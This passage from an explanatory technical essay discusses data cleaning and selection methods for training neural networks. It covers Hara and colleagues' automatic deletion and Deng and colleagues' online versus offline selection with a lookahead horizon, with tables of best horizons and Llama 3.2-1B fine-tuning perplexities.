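The preprint by Hara and colleagues describes users looking through the suggested examples and removing the inappropriate ones, but in the experiment the program deleted the top $m$ automatically. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out the mismatch and doubted that people without domain knowledge could do the inspection. The reviewer would have had no idea which of the suggested images in the appendix to remove. The conference version instead says that the algorithm cleans the data automatically.

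The results are therefore evidence for automatic deletion, but they don't show how well a person would do with the same list. Someone who kept the images that looked correctly labelled might lose part of the benefit, since replay tended to choose confusing images as well as mislabelled ones. Hara and colleagues argue that some of these images should be removed instead of relabelled, because they are so atypical that even people can't label them confidently.

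Inspecting examples by hand is still worthwhile when the training data will be used again. A correct but rare example can be scored as harmful because of one run's random seed or a gap in the validation set, and a person may recognize that it belongs in the dataset. Another reviewer considered the experiments not yet very useful in practice compared with other cleaning methods. That seems fair for MNIST, where the model misclassified few test images even before cleaning.

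### Choosing data during training

Cleaning a dataset this way takes a full training run, a backward pass and a second training run. Deng and colleagues call this offline selection and compare it with online selection, which chooses the examples for each batch during a single run. They describe each as looking some number of steps $K$ ahead.

At each step, the online method draws $N$ candidates at random and scores each one by estimating how much higher the validation loss would be $K$ steps later if training left it out now. It trains on the $B$ candidates with the highest scores. If $K=0$, the score covers only the immediate effect, as in the earlier method GREATS. If $K$ reaches the end of training, the score covers the candidate's whole effect, which offline selection estimates from a finished run.

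Scoring candidates by their effect several steps ahead can change which ones are selected. Suppose leaving out candidate A would shift a model's two parameters by (0.3, 0), leaving out B would shift them by (0, 0.1), and the validation gradient is (1, 1). The immediate scores are 0.3 and 0.1, so A looks three times as valuable. If each later update halves any shift in the first parameter and leaves the second alone, the scores after two more steps are 0.075 and 0.1, and B is the better choice. But each extra step adds to the error of the estimate, so looking further ahead is not always better.

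A candidate's effect $K$ steps later depends on the updates in between, which haven't happened yet when the program selects examples. The program could train ahead for $K$ steps and then return, which multiplies the compute, or use the current gradients in place of the later ones. Deng and colleagues describe the online score as evaluated at the current parameters, which suggests the second option, but their pseudocode doesn't specify how to do this.

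### The best horizon

Deng and colleagues tested selection on the two small MNIST networks, trained with AdamW for 20 epochs. Each step drew 64 candidates and kept 32. For the fully connected network they tried horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps at three learning rates:

| Learning rate | Best $K$ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 25 |

The best horizon grew as the learning rate fell, as their error analysis predicts. However, 25 was the longest horizon they tried, so the best one at the lowest rate may be longer. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, the best horizon was only five times longer, so a developer can't keep the product of the two constant. The researchers recommend tuning $K$ together with the learning rate. The sweep covers one small network and appears to pick the best $K$ by its test error, so the three values are unlikely to carry over to other models.

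They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on two instruction-following datasets, Alpaca and Tulu 3, where the best $K$ was 2. The table shows perplexity on a question-answering test after fine-tuning on Tulu 3. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better and 1 is perfect. Each column gives the share of candidates kept when training either all the parameters or only small added matrices (LoRA).

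| Method | All parameters, 50% kept | All parameters, 80% kept | LoRA, 50% kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 ± 0.063 | 2.175 ± 0.081 | 1.955 ± 0.027 | 1.910 ± 0.065 |
| SGD-based estimate, online | 2.029 ± 0.034 | 2.055 ± 0.077 | 1.810 ± 0.026 | 1.872 ± 0.016 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 ± 0.021 | 1.939 ± 0.017 | 1.868 ± 0.028 | 1.872 ± 0.061 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 ± 0.045 | 1.933 ± 0.018 | 1.764 ± 0.021 | 1.859 ± 0.012 |

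Online AdamW-influence had the lowest perplexity in every column. It clearly beat the offline version for LoRA with half the candidates kept, but with 80% kept the two were within error bars of each other. In all four main settings, online selection with a short horizon matched or beat offline selection, and it did better with AdamW-influence than with the SGD-based estimate.

Factors besides estimation error could favor online selection here. The researchers tried several horizons for the online methods and kept the best by validation performance, while the offline method had no such setting to tune. Offline scores also have to carry over to a new run with different batches, while online scores apply to the run in progress.

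The paper describes no run that picked candidates at random or trained on all of them. The results therefore compare the selection methods with one another, but they don't show whether selection beats ordinary training. The group-removal problem is also worse in online selection, which discards up to half of every batch based on individual scores and so can keep several near-copies of one useful example. Picking candidates one at a time and rescoring the rest after each pick would reduce this duplication but take more compute.

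### When to score the whole run

Deng and colleagues expect offline selection to remain competitive, and sometimes to do better, when the learning rate is small, training is short or the selection is for late-stage fine-tuning. In those cases the estimate stays accurate over the whole run, and it includes long-lasting effects that a short horizon misses.

Offline scoring also produces a ranked list of examples that a person can inspect, and developers can reuse the cleaned data for other models. Online selection produces a trained model. At each step it chooses examples based on what that model has learned so far, so an example it discarded early might have been useful later. Averaged whole-run scores are therefore the better starting point for a shared dataset, provided they pass a retraining test, but a short horizon is safer for a single long run at a high learning rate.
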